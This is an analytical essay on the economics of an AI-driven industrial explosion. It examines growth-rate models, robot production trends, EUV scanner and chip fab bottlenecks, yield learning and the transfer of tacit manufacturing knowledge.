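The choice of final goal hardly matters either. Under the turnpike theorem, a planner with enough time should always build up the fastest-growing mix first, then switch to the goods it wants. A rougher calculation in the same part suggests that total output would double in about five years if investors put 13% of national output into a separate, fully automated sector, and in about twelve years even if they put in only 0.1%.

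These times are counted from the day full automation works everywhere. Binder notes that a slow start would lengthen them, but that the economy may already have shifted towards automation by then, which would shorten them. The model includes neither effect.

### Older and cheaper ways to make things

In the first two parts of the series, robots follow the methods that American industry used in 2017. Firms chose those methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low, so they bought durable machines to save on workers. In a robot economy, labour would be cheap and interest rates high. The third part of the series lets industries switch to other methods that exist now or existed in the past, and Binder's central estimate of the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 per year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

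Some of the gain comes from dropping what only humans need, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. Binder trusts this change most. Combined with cutting construction times to the fastest demonstrated, it gives a growth rate of 0.88 per year, or a doubling time of about nine months. Managing every plant as well as the best ones raises the rate a little more.

Cheaper, less durable equipment also shortens the doubling time. If the economy doubles every year, a machine built to last thirty years will be a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all its life, so it pays to build one that costs less and wears out sooner. Industries could also go back to using more workers and fewer machines, since robot labour in the model costs about 8% of a human wage.

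American history offers a check on this last point. Over the past seventy years the country's Von Neumann rate, calculated with free labour, has more than halved, because firms kept replacing workers with machines and so tied up more capital for each unit of output. Binder's model picks the cheapest method for each of 97 comparable goods from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. If he uses only goods comparable in physical units, such as tonnes, and removes what only humans need, the rate is 1.12, a doubling in a little over seven months. Rates near the top of the range depend on comparing goods by inflation-adjusted value across decades in which the goods changed, and on rough guesses about how flimsy equipment can get. He also did not recalculate the cost of depleting mines and oil fields for the new methods. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds another limit, the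 time a power source needs to generate as much energy as went into building it.

### How fast robot makers expand today

Robot production now has an average doubling time of about three years across five kinds of robot, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. Production of some of the newest types is growing faster.

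| Type | Units made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière warn against extrapolating the trend in humanoid robots. The numbers are tiny, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity because the machines cannot yet do much useful work.

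If robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs, demand for them would jump. Wartime production gives some idea of how fast output could respond. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. From such cases, Denain and Rivière estimate that production of established robot types could double every 10 to 16 months.

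The first component to limit humanoid production would be the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a basic humanoid needs six, so existing suppliers could equip at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if they had no other customers. That is about thirty times current humanoid output. Reducers need micrometre tolerances but don't need clean rooms, so Denain and Rivière expect supply to grow. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable three years after a surge in demand, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

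This evidence applies mostly to the start of an industrial explosion, because Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and mostly set aside robots building robots. Their figures therefore do not refute a one-year doubling time for a fully automated economy, though they show that one little-known part can limit how fast an entire product is made. Binder checks his transition model, in which the robot population passes 20 million in about the fourth year, against Epoch AI's figures and finds the two broadly comparable for the early years.

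### A few points of growth, or a doubling every year

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI will contribute about 1% to American output over a decade, and objects that it in effect holds AI at its 2023 abilities. His own forecast holds almost everything constant except the ability to automate. Because the two estimates rest on such different assumptions, neither can be used to test the other.

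Trammell and Korinek show how standard growth theory can produce slow growth while machines need workers and a sharp acceleration once they do not. If machines can make more machines unaided, capital can grow rapidly even while some services still depend on people.

Land and natural resources would slow this growth. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, the long-run growth rate is the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to factors nobody can produce. Capital now earns about 33% of income, so that share is 67% and growth is 1.5 times technical progress. If robots replaced labour and the only fixed factor left were land, which would earn 5% of income, growth would be 20 times technical progress. With technical progress of 1% a year, the economy would grow by about 20% a year and double every three and a half years. That is much faster than historical growth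 but well below Binder's rates, which come from a model with no fixed factor, although he adds some costs of resource depletion separately.

The evidence on past automation partly supports both camps. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Automating new tasks has therefore mattered much more than improving the machines that do tasks already automated. But the finding also implies that a fast-improving technology adds little while it is confined to some tasks. Binder replies that workers can move to whatever tasks remain, though this covers only a modest number of leftover jobs. His rates apply in full only when machines can do everything the growing industries need.

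The tables also lack fine detail, because each industry in them is an average of many plants. If 1% of an industry makes a part that everyone needs, and its capacity takes four years to double, it barely affects the industry's average but would eventually limit how fast everything else could grow.

Binder's results have so far risen with finer tables. The American rate with free labour is 0.54 with 45 industries, 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398. This gives some reassurance that coarse tables don't overstate growth, but it doesn't extend to capital, because the official data on plant and equipment cover only about 70 industries. Each of the 398 gets the figure for its parent group, so the model treats a chip factory as about as capital-heavy as electronics manufacturing in general. The third part partly addresses this by giving semiconductor plants an extra delay for commissioning, but whether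 chips are the hidden bottleneck remains in dispute.

Some readers doubt that anyone would want so much output. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. Growth beyond that would need new kinds of demand, which he thinks would most likely come from competition between states and firms for power.

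*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is Moorhouse's interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Trammell and Korinek also decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a sceptical essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, also predicts that AI will speed up scientific and technological progress, but its growth forecasts are orders of magnitude lower than those of the explosion's theorists.

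Binder argues that rapid doubling is likely because countries compete. He expects regulation and slow adoption to delay it by some years, but if one country bans robot factories, he expects another to build them and grow rich, and the country with the ban to remain tempted to follow. That may be a fair reading of how governments behave, but it is a political judgement, and the input-output tables provide no evidence for it.

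## Chipmaking tools and the time it takes to add fabs

Unlike the average electronics plant in Binder's tables, a leading fab has most of its cost in specialised machines, some of which only one or two firms can make. The number of fabs can keep doubling only if the output of those firms and their suppliers doubles too.

### The chain behind an EUV machine

The hardest of these machines to multiply is the EUV scanner, which prints the finest patterns. A former ASML engineer, fernandovd, in *Terafab*, describes the current model as a 180-tonne machine with roughly 100,000 parts. Its most specialised parts come from a handful of firms:

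- Trumpf, in Germany, makes the high-power carbon dioxide lasers.
- Cymer, an American firm that ASML bought in 2013, makes the light source, in which the laser hits each droplet of molten tin twice, 50,000 times a second.
- Zeiss, also German, makes the mirrors. If a mirror were as big as Germany, its tallest bump would be less than a millimetre high.
- VDL, in the Netherlands, makes several of the modules that move parts with great precision.

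ASML's staff assemble the machines mostly by hand in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. Zeiss also finishes its mirrors by hand, and its specialists train for years. Doubling ASML's output would require all of these firms to double theirs, and fernandovd says they are already running at full capacity. Many smaller optics and vacuum firms would also have to grow.

A rich newcomer could try to buy directly from ASML's suppliers, but ASML's own plant contains many years of their output. China's attempt to build its own chipmaking industry shows how long copying the supply chain can take. After more than two decades of heavy state support, Chinese engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine by December 2025, according to a Reuters report that fernandovd cites, and they expect to make chips with it in 2028. ASML reached a similar stage in 2008.

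Fabs also need many non-EUV machines. ASML sold 121 lithography systems in the third quarter of 2026, and 104 of them used longer wavelengths, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron compete to sell machines that deposit and etch films, and KLA leads in inspection. Buyers can therefore spread a surge in orders for deposition and etching tools over several firms, but a fab cannot open until it has all the types of tools it needs.

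### How many machines ASML makes

ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025, and fernandovd reports that it plans 60 for 2026 and 80 for 2027. ASML sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million ($270 million) each. Patel expects production to reach about 100 a year by 2030, according to *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, 2ooks' notes on his interview.

Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Some customers already want to order machines for 2030, and ASML is considering expanding beyond its announced plans.

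Chipmakers had about 330 EUV scanners in volume production at the end of 2025. If ASML meets its targets and nobody retires a machine, the number will grow by 18% in 2026 and 21% in 2027. ASML also hopes to raise the scanners' speed from up to 220 wafers an hour in the current model to about 330 by 2030. One hundred of these faster machines would add three times as much printing capacity in 2030 as ASML's 48 machines added in 2025, so yearly additions would double about every three years. Chip output will grow less than printing capacity because each wafer needs more passes through the scanner on newer nodes. A current Nvidia processor needs about 15 EUV layers, and Intel's coming 14A process may need 20 to 25.

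### The Samsung engineer's forecast

The Samsung engineer expects advanced chip capacity to grow by only 17–18% a year even with AGI, mainly because so many steps are physical processes that take time. An EUV machine takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation in the fab, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. New equipment has to run for weeks or months before slow-developing faults appear. The engineer also cites Epoch AI's finding that lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute.

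The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little because machines already do almost everything in a leading fab except maintenance and repair. Technicians are scarce now, but an entry-level course lasts only 8 to 10 weeks. Perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1%, by reducing scrap and improving yield.

The engineer guesses that AI would speed up growth by 20–30%, rather than adding up these delays, and applies this to the industry's projection of 14%. After three years, capacity would be about 10% higher than projected. The post also gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is about right, since 65 a quarter would be nearly four times what ASML sold in the third quarter of 2026.

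ASML's plans cast some doubt on the engineer's forecast. Under those plans, the number of scanners should grow by 18–21% a year with people doing the work, and the engineer expects capacity to grow only that fast with AGI. The comparison is rough because memory makers buy many of the machines and newer chips need more layers.

A long assembly time also limits growth less than the engineer implies. Even if a scanner takes nine months to build and install, a company with ten times as many assembly bays, workers and parts can make ten times as many scanners a year after the initial nine-month delay.

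The argument is weakest on robots. The engineer considers what robots could do inside fabs, where little manual work remains, but not what they could do at ASML or Zeiss, where people do most of the assembly and mirror finishing. Robots as skilled as those people would relieve the shortage that the engineer lists first. Such robots may be a long way off. The engineer doubts that humanoid robots will arrive within ten years, but claims the forecast would hold even if they arrived tomorrow.

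The engineer names evidence that would count against this view. One example is ASML increasing production from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years with the help of AI. Another is a method of printing fine patterns that doesn't use EUV and can be scaled up quickly. Either would be visible well before the additional chips appeared.

### Building more to make up for the wait

A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised the same problem, suggesting that advanced chips were plausibly the main bottleneck to doubling physical capital and that doubling their production every year with current technology could be tricky. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied with his point about overbuilding chipmaking. He added that he was calculating how fast an economy could grow once its whole capital stock was arranged for growth, rather than how fast it could grow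 from today's stock.

The commenter still questioned whether more spending could quickly expand such a complex industry, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling instead of the first. Even so, the commenter thought this was unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion.

The lag equation from the previous section, λ = k·exp(−λτ), can test Binder's reply. Here λ is the growth rate, τ is the average lag, and k is how much new capital one unit of working capital can produce in a year.

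Suppose first that a chipmaker pays for its own growth. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, typically spends 30–50% of its revenue on plant and equipment, according to Conversable Economist's *semiconductors moores law and rocks law* (2025). Assume that the company spends 40%, that its capacity grows by 14% a year, and that 15% of its equipment wears out each year, a rate in line with Binder's data for electronics makers. Its yearly spending then equals 29% of its capital, so its yearly revenue equals about 73% of its capital. If it put all its revenue into plant, it could replace the worn 15% and add nearly 60%, which makes k about 0.6. This estimate is high, because a real chipmaker also has to buy materials and electricity.

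Binder's rule, which sets the lag τ at half the construction time, gave one to two years for a leading fab. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* puts the time from concept to volume production at five years, which by the same rule would make the lag two and a half years. The rule may overstate the lag for the most expensive machines, which arrive late in the project, though their makers buy materials many months earlier.

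| Average lag | Doubling time with k = 0.6 (years) | k needed to double every year | Total fab capital per unit of working fabs, doubling every year | The same at a growth rate of 2 per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 1 year | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 2 years | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 55 |
| 2.5 years | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 148 |

A chipmaker that relied on its own revenue would take about two years to double and could not double every year even with a six-month lag. Binder's reply therefore depends on the rest of the economy paying for fabs. The last two columns show how much it would have to pay, expressed as exp(λτ), the ratio of all fab capital, including unfinished fabs, to the capital in working fabs.

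With a two-year lag and a doubling every year, three fabs would be under construction for each one in operation. If, for illustration, working fabs were 2% of the economy's capital, the unfinished ones would bring the total to 8%. A fast-growing economy could support that. At a growth rate of 2 per year (a doubling about every four months), the top of Binder's range for an economy with improved methods, the same lag would require more fab capital than the economy's entire stock of capital in operation. Cutting the lag to one year would reduce the requirement to about 15% of that stock. So Binder's reply works for yearly doubling, but at the faster rate it works only if fabs also become much quicker to build.

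Binder's own figures support the claim at the slower pace. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an average lag of two years for every building in the economy would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49 per year. The same lag in fabs alone should lower it far less, if fabs are as small a part of the economy as he thinks.

That depends partly on how much compute AI workers need. Binder assumes they need roughly as much as a human brain. He accepts that requirements a thousand times higher could slow growth severely, but he expects them to fall quickly. Even if chips are a small share of costs, a shortage could still limit growth if every robot needs a fixed set of them.

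The equation also assumes that growth is already steady, with many unfinished fabs at every stage. At the start of an industrial explosion, those fabs would not exist. For example, Zeiss might need a year to expand mirror production, ASML another year to build more scanners, and a fab six months to install and qualify them and six more to produce its first wafers. The first additional chips would then arrive three years after the decision to expand, regardless of spending. Later expansions could overlap, so this delay would not apply to every doubling.

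This start-up delay explains much of the difference between the two forecasts. Over the Samsung engineer's two to three years, most new capacity will come from projects already under way. Binder allows roughly four years for the first doubling, which would leave time for fabs ordered early to open.

### Which delays robots could shorten

Delays in chipmaking come from queues, organisation and physics. Customers wait in queues because others ordered first. Organisational delays include training, planning and permits. Physical delays last as long as a reaction or test takes, whoever runs it.

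ASML has a backlog of orders for its EUV machines, and Stacy Rasgon, a semiconductor analyst at Bernstein, estimates that a new customer would wait a couple of years for one (Jacobs, 2026, *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin*). Chips themselves take up to 26 weeks from order to delivery, including about six weeks for assembly, testing and packaging, according to the trade news site EMSNow.

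| Delay | Typical length | Main cause | What robots could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customer's wait for an EUV machine | about 2 years | Queue | Shorten it by expanding ASML and its suppliers |
| Training a technician | 8 weeks to 2 years | Organisation | Remove it, since one robot's skills can be copied to others |
| Assembling an EUV machine | 4–5 months | Organisation and skilled labour | Work day and night on many machines at once |
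| Installing it in a fab | 3–4 months | Organisation and physics | Speed up fitting, but not all of the test runs |
| Testing equipment for slow faults | weeks to months | Physics | Very little |
| Hardening concrete | about 1 month | Physics | Very little, unless builders use other materials |
| Making and packaging a chip | up to 26 weeks | Physics and queues | Cut waits between machines |

Zeiss must polish and measure each mirror many times, but it could work on more mirrors at once if it had more equipment and skilled workers. Robots with the same skills would increase the number of mirrors finished each year, even if each mirror took as long as it does now.

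The physical steps would take at least roughly nine months, even if each succeeded the first time: one for concrete, two for testing equipment and six for the first finished chips. Every further round of trial wafers would add months. Most of the present lag of a new fab therefore seems to come from queues and organisation, and robots and AI could shorten these delays. With a nine-month lag, doubling every year would require a k of about 1.2.

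### Terafab and the target of a terawatt a year

Elon Musk is attempting an expansion about as large as the argument requires. In March 2026 he announced Terafab, a joint project of his companies Tesla and SpaceX that would make processors, memory and photomasks, and package and test the chips, on one site. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project* reports a target of about one terawatt of chips a year, most of them for satellites. Musk put the world's current output of AI compute at about 20 gigawatts a year, or 2% of what his companies will eventually need. He gave no date for reaching the target.

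Growing from 20 gigawatts to a terawatt takes between five and six doublings. That is less than six years at one doubling a year, but about 24 years at the Samsung engineer's growth rate of 17–18% a year.

The former ASML engineer calculated that making a terawatt of chips a year would require 600 million processors a year if they resembled Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which draw about 1.67 kilowatts each, including their share of the server rack.

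| Input | Needed each year | Current output or capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge processor wafers | 25–30 million | 3.5–4 million at TSMC |
| Stacks of fast memory | 4.8 billion | 300–400 million worldwide in 2026 |
| Wafers for advanced packaging | 60 million | about 1.5 million at TSMC by late 2026 |

Musk's own wafer plans also fall short of the target. Jacobs reports that Musk spoke of starting with 100,000 wafers a month and eventually reaching a million. Even if all 12 million wafers a year at the higher rate went into Blackwell-like processors, with the memory coming from elsewhere, they would provide about half a terawatt of compute.

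fernandovd calculates that printing a terawatt of chips a year would take about 430 EUV scanners, including those for memory and networking chips. This is probably too few. He assumes that each scanner prints 220 wafers an hour and runs 85% of the time. At that rate, a third of the world's 330 scanners could make 12 million wafers a year with 15 EUV layers each, which is about three times TSMC's whole leading-edge output. TSMC very likely has at least a third of the scanners, so real machines seem to print much more slowly than he assumes. His later estimate of 80 to 160 scanners for 50 to 100 gigawatts a year implies nearly four times as many per gigawatt.

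Patel's figure is even higher, at 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, or 3,500 for a terawatt. ASML would need 35 years to build that many at 100 a year, which strengthens the former ASML engineer's conclusion that the target is out of reach within a decade.

Patel's ratio also shows that AI compute can grow quickly for a while without a matching increase in fabs. The 330 scanners in use at the end of 2025 could support about 94 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they printed nothing else, compared with roughly 20 gigawatts now. 2ooks projects about 700 scanners by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts a year. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026) also gives 200 gigawatts as a possible ceiling on yearly additions. AI chips could double in volume about three times by taking over capacity from phones and computers. After that, output could grow only as fast as chipmakers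 added scanners or got more from each one.

Musk's companies have so far committed far less money than a terawatt would need. In May 2026 SpaceX told officials in Grimes County, Texas, that it would invest $55 billion, and perhaps as much as $119 billion, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). fernandovd cites a Bernstein estimate that fabs for a terawatt a year would cost $5–13 trillion. At that price, $119 billion would buy 9 to 24 gigawatts of yearly output, which is still roughly comparable to the world's present output of AI chips.

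Construction of the first phase, worth $16.8 billion, started in October 2026. It was the largest non-residential project to begin in the United States that month, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026), a Hungarian report from November. In early October, Musk confirmed talks with TSMC, but he has since denied that TSMC would run the plant and said that his own companies will build and operate it. He has not ruled out leasing part of it to TSMC.

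Intel joined the project in April and is to supply its 14A process, so Terafab won't have to develop its own, which fernandovd thinks would take a newcomer about a decade. He considers 50 to 100 gigawatts a year a credible goal over ten years, at a cost of several trillion dollars. Even the first machines may arrive slowly, because ASML already has orders into 2027 and beyond. Unless Intel gives up some of its own scanners, Terafab will have to wait behind the existing chipmakers.

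## Copying a fab: yield learning and tacit knowledge

A company that has every machine for a fab still has to get them to produce working chips. Two fabs with identical equipment can finish the same number of wafers a month but produce very different numbers of working chips, because one leaves more defects on each wafer.

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that each one ruins the chip it hits. If a wafer has D defects per square centimetre on average, a chip of area A gets A × D of them on average. Now divide the chip into n tiny patches. Each patch has a defect with probability AD/n, so the chance that every patch is clean is (1 − AD/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches

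yield = exp(−A × D)

A chip of 8 cm² is about the size of the largest AI processors. In a fab with 0.5 defects per cm², its yield is exp(−4), or about 2%. In a cleaner fab with 0.1 defects per cm², its yield is exp(−0.8), or about 45%. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 65 such chips, so the first fab gets about one good chip per wafer and the second gets about 29. Defects reduce the yield of small chips much less. A chip of 1 cm² would yield 61% in the first fab and 90% in the second.

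Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched. Semiconductor Digest gives a formula from the American chip industry's trade association that allows for this:

yield = (1 + A × D/α)^(−α)

The cluster factor α is about 2 for relatively simple processes and higher for complex ones. As α rises, the formula approaches the exponential. With α at 2, the two fabs would yield 11% and 51%. Designers also add spare circuits, so makers can often sell a chip that has a defect.

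Neither formula covers faults that repeat on every wafer, such as a film that always comes out too thin near the edge. KLA (2018), which makes inspection equipment, says that fabs fix almost all of these systematic losses as their yields rise, and that random defects from the machines or the surroundings then cause most of the remaining loss. How fast a new fab does this depends partly on how much it can take over from an older one.

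### Intel's Copy Exactly

In the 1980s, Intel's yields fell each time it moved a new process from development into a factory, then slowly recovered. The curve was so regular that employees called it the "Intel U" (Intel, 1998). Competitors had higher yields and transferred new processes faster.

At that time each Intel factory could choose newer equipment and adjust the settings, which its engineers saw as improvements. With the 1-micron process, the second and third factories needed several months of emergency work to catch up with the first, and each repeated much of the same learning. With the next, 0.8-micron process, a reliability problem delayed one new factory by three months, and yields took about a year to match.

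Intel then introduced a method called Copy Exactly. Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, unless that was physically impossible or a change offered an overwhelming advantage. They matched gas flows, temperatures, software versions, the diameter of pipes and the number of bends in them. An engineer could not fit a different pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line, even if the pressure stayed the same, because the two arrangements might behave differently as conditions changed or parts aged. Such details could matter, as the length of a cooling hose had once had catastrophic effects on a process. Intel also copied suppliers and training methods. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk at Stanford, an Intel executive says that the factories even had the same paint and tiles. When the 21 people at a meeting asked to vote on the policy, he told them that his vote would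 outweigh all of theirs.

Engineers compared each new factory with the development line at four stages: what went into each machine, what came out of each step, how simple test circuits performed, and how the finished chips performed. If a measurement didn't match, they had to find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting something else, because the adjustment might create a mismatch in something nobody was measuring.

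Intel reports that two new factories running the 0.5-micron process matched the development line's yields from the start, and that factories running the 0.25-micron process did so from their first test wafers. In one case, a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring, and engineers traced it within a week to a typing error in a recipe. They had only two possible causes to check, because almost everything else was the same. Ten differences between two factories make 45 pairs that could interact, and a hundred differences make 4,950.

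These are Intel's own results, and they compare successive generations of technology, so other practices changed between them too. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998), also from Intel, likewise attributes the earlier limits on output to uncontrolled innovation by engineers.

Copying a fab this way slows improvements. According to WikiChip, once Intel had approved a supplier's part, nobody could modify it. Intel's rules for its own process were somewhat looser. Anyone could propose a change, but all the sites had to adopt it together, normally within a week. Engineers still disliked losing the freedom to tune their own factory. Intel did not use the method in process development, where it would have discouraged new ideas.

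Copy Exactly also needs a steady supply of identical machines. An industry trying to double its fabs every year would be tempted to redesign scanners to make them quicker to build, or to bring in new suppliers of pumps and valves. After each change, engineers at new fabs would have to relearn how to get the machines working well, which would use up some of the time saved in building them.

### How much chipmakers learn, and from whom

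Economists usually measure learning by how far unit cost falls each time a producer's total past output doubles. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) estimated this for computer memory chips, using quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on 32 firms and seven generations of chip. Costs fell by 20% per doubling on average, with estimates for different chips ranging from 10% to 27%. Most of this learning took the form of higher yields. Early in a chip's production run, as much as 90% of output could be faulty, compared with less than 10% later.

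They also estimated how much each firm learned from others, by defining its experience as

experience = own output + a × other domestic output + b × foreign output

On average, a chip made by a domestic rival added 0.28 times as much to a firm's experience as a chip the firm made itself, and a chip made by a foreign firm added 0.32 times as much. A firm therefore learned about three times as much from making a chip as from a rival making one, and the rival's country made no clear difference. Suppose a firm has made 10 million chips, its domestic rivals another 10 million and foreign firms 20 million. Its experience is then equivalent to making 19.2 million chips itself, and nearly half of that comes from other firms.

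Learning carried over weakly from one generation of memory chip to the next, with a detectable effect in only two of the seven generations. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied another type of memory chip and found that learning carried over across all generations. The disagreement matters because the industry changes nodes every few years, and if carry-over is weak, each new node would start near the bottom of the learning curve.

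Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares using a model of competition. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds smaller learning effects in the same industry after accounting for firms that make several products. It also finds that learning is faster early in a chip's life. According to *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors*, a set of lecture slides, there had been no rigorous work on these questions since 1994, although the industry had changed a great deal. Goldberg and Juhász have since examined a broader industry and again find large spillovers across borders. They think chip designers and equipment suppliers carry much of this knowledge between manufacturers, and warn that firms can choose to withhold it.

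None of these estimates shows directly whether a firm's second plant can start where its first one left off. Irwin and Klenow had no data on individual plants, and they quote conflicting accounts of whether learning transfers between them. A study of Japanese chipmakers concluded that it transferred only partly, because yields depended on conditions in each plant. IBM's engineers reported that their plants in Germany and Vermont exchanged information regularly and that yields rose at both.

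Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, find that some knowledge is specific to the place where engineers developed a process, so the firm loses it when the process moves to a factory. Transfers went better when the two sites were near each other and had the same equipment, which supports Intel's reasoning. They also find that yields rise because engineers work to improve them, and not from production volume alone. Introducing a new process drew engineers away from older ones and slowed learning on them. AI engineers could remove this problem, since a fab could run as many as it had computers for.

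More engineers would still need evidence from wafers, and that evidence is noisy. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) used detailed yield data from five fabs to simulate the same controlled experiment in each. Random variation was high in all but the best fabs. In a companion paper, Bohn estimated that the learning lost to noise ranged from 10% to more than 100% of what an experiment could have taught, and he described some experiments as "little better than coin flipping".

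In the yield model, if the true yield is 45%, chance alone makes the result from one wafer of 65 chips vary by about six percentage points. If an engineer tries a change that raises yield by two points, it takes 76 wafers with the change and 76 without it for the improvement to be twice the random error, and real fabs have other sources of variation. A better analyst can design a better experiment but still can't get a reliable answer from a handful of wafers.

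### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's Arizona site is the best recent test of copying a leading fab to a new country. TSMC had tried this once before with an American plant called WaferTech, which took four years to reach normal operations, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*. Even then, its profit margins on identical products stayed 20–25% below those in Taiwan. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, called the early years "a series of ugly surprises".

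TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021. TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) dates the start of high-volume production to the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years later, after delays that included labour disputes. The second fab's building was complete by January 2026. TSMC planned to install the machines that year and start volume production in the second half of 2027, at least eighteen months after the building was finished.

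Reported yields at TSMC's Arizona fabs are good. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American division said on a webinar that the share of usable chips was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, according to a participant whose account appeared in Taipei Times (2024). *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (Hawkins, 2024) quotes a more careful statement by TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, who was confident of delivering the same quality and reliability as in Taiwan. In January 2026 Wei said that key measures at the Arizona fabs were approaching Taiwanese levels (Wang and Kuo, *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands*). This is a weaker claim than the one made in October 2024, perhaps because the early figure covered a small volume or a favourable product, or because Wei was including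 measures other than yield. The new fab still seems to have come close to matching the old ones within about a year of reaching volume production.

TSMC helped its first Arizona fab by bringing experienced engineers from Taiwan, training many of its American recruits in Taiwan, and choosing a process already well established in its Taiwanese fabs. According to TSMC's *YED*, an advertisement for a yield engineer in Arizona, the first fab runs the N5 and N4 processes, the second will run N3, and the third will run N2 and later processes and be in production by 2030. N3 has been in volume production in Taiwan since late 2022, so Arizona will get it about five years later. The advertisement also shows that the site has its own department for reducing defects, so even a copied process needs some local work.

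TSMC keeps its newest process close to its researchers. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the company reserves land in Taiwan for new processes because they need "tight integration with R&D operations". The company also forecast that new overseas fabs would reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. The costs of copying a fab abroad therefore persist even if its yields match those in Taiwan, though TSMC doesn't say how much of the margin loss comes from wages, construction or output.

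Developing a new process takes much longer than copying one. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, build the capacity and reach high volume. He has a commercial reason to say so, since long lead times discourage rivals, but TSMC's own schedule supports his estimate. Terafab will fall between copying and developing a process, because Intel is to supply an existing one but Musk's companies plan to run the site themselves.

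### Tacit knowledge and workers that can be copied

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without having put it into words, and sometimes without being able to. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that we can know more than we can tell. The sociologist Harry Collins found a clear example in the early 1970s, when he followed British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and none had relied on published descriptions alone. The laser needed a certain electrical lead to be short, and some builders had kept it short without realising that it mattered.

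Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, write that engineers developed many chipmaking process steps through "art and know-how rather than science", and that these steps are hard to repeat on other equipment or at another site. Whether AI workers would remove this difficulty depends on why the knowledge was not written down.

Some of a fab's tacit knowledge is tacit only because nobody wrote it down. A technician may know that one machine drifts after cleaning, or an engineer may remember why a setting changed three years ago. AI workers that can be copied should remove most of this problem. An AI that helped run the first fab could record every fault and repair, and its copies could start work at the next fab with the same memory. TSMC now transfers some of this knowledge by moving people, but it can't send the same engineer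 to ten sites at once. The remaining barrier would be ownership, because a chipmaker has little reason to let a rival copy its most experienced AI worker.

Manual skill, which matters more at Zeiss and ASML than inside a leading fab, is harder to pass on. A robot would have to practise, not just read an expert's notes, and it would need sensors good enough to detect what the expert feels or sees. But once one robot had learned, others with the same body could copy the skill, whereas each human apprentice has to start again. Robots would not be identical, so each would need some calibration, and a new model of hand might need fresh practice.

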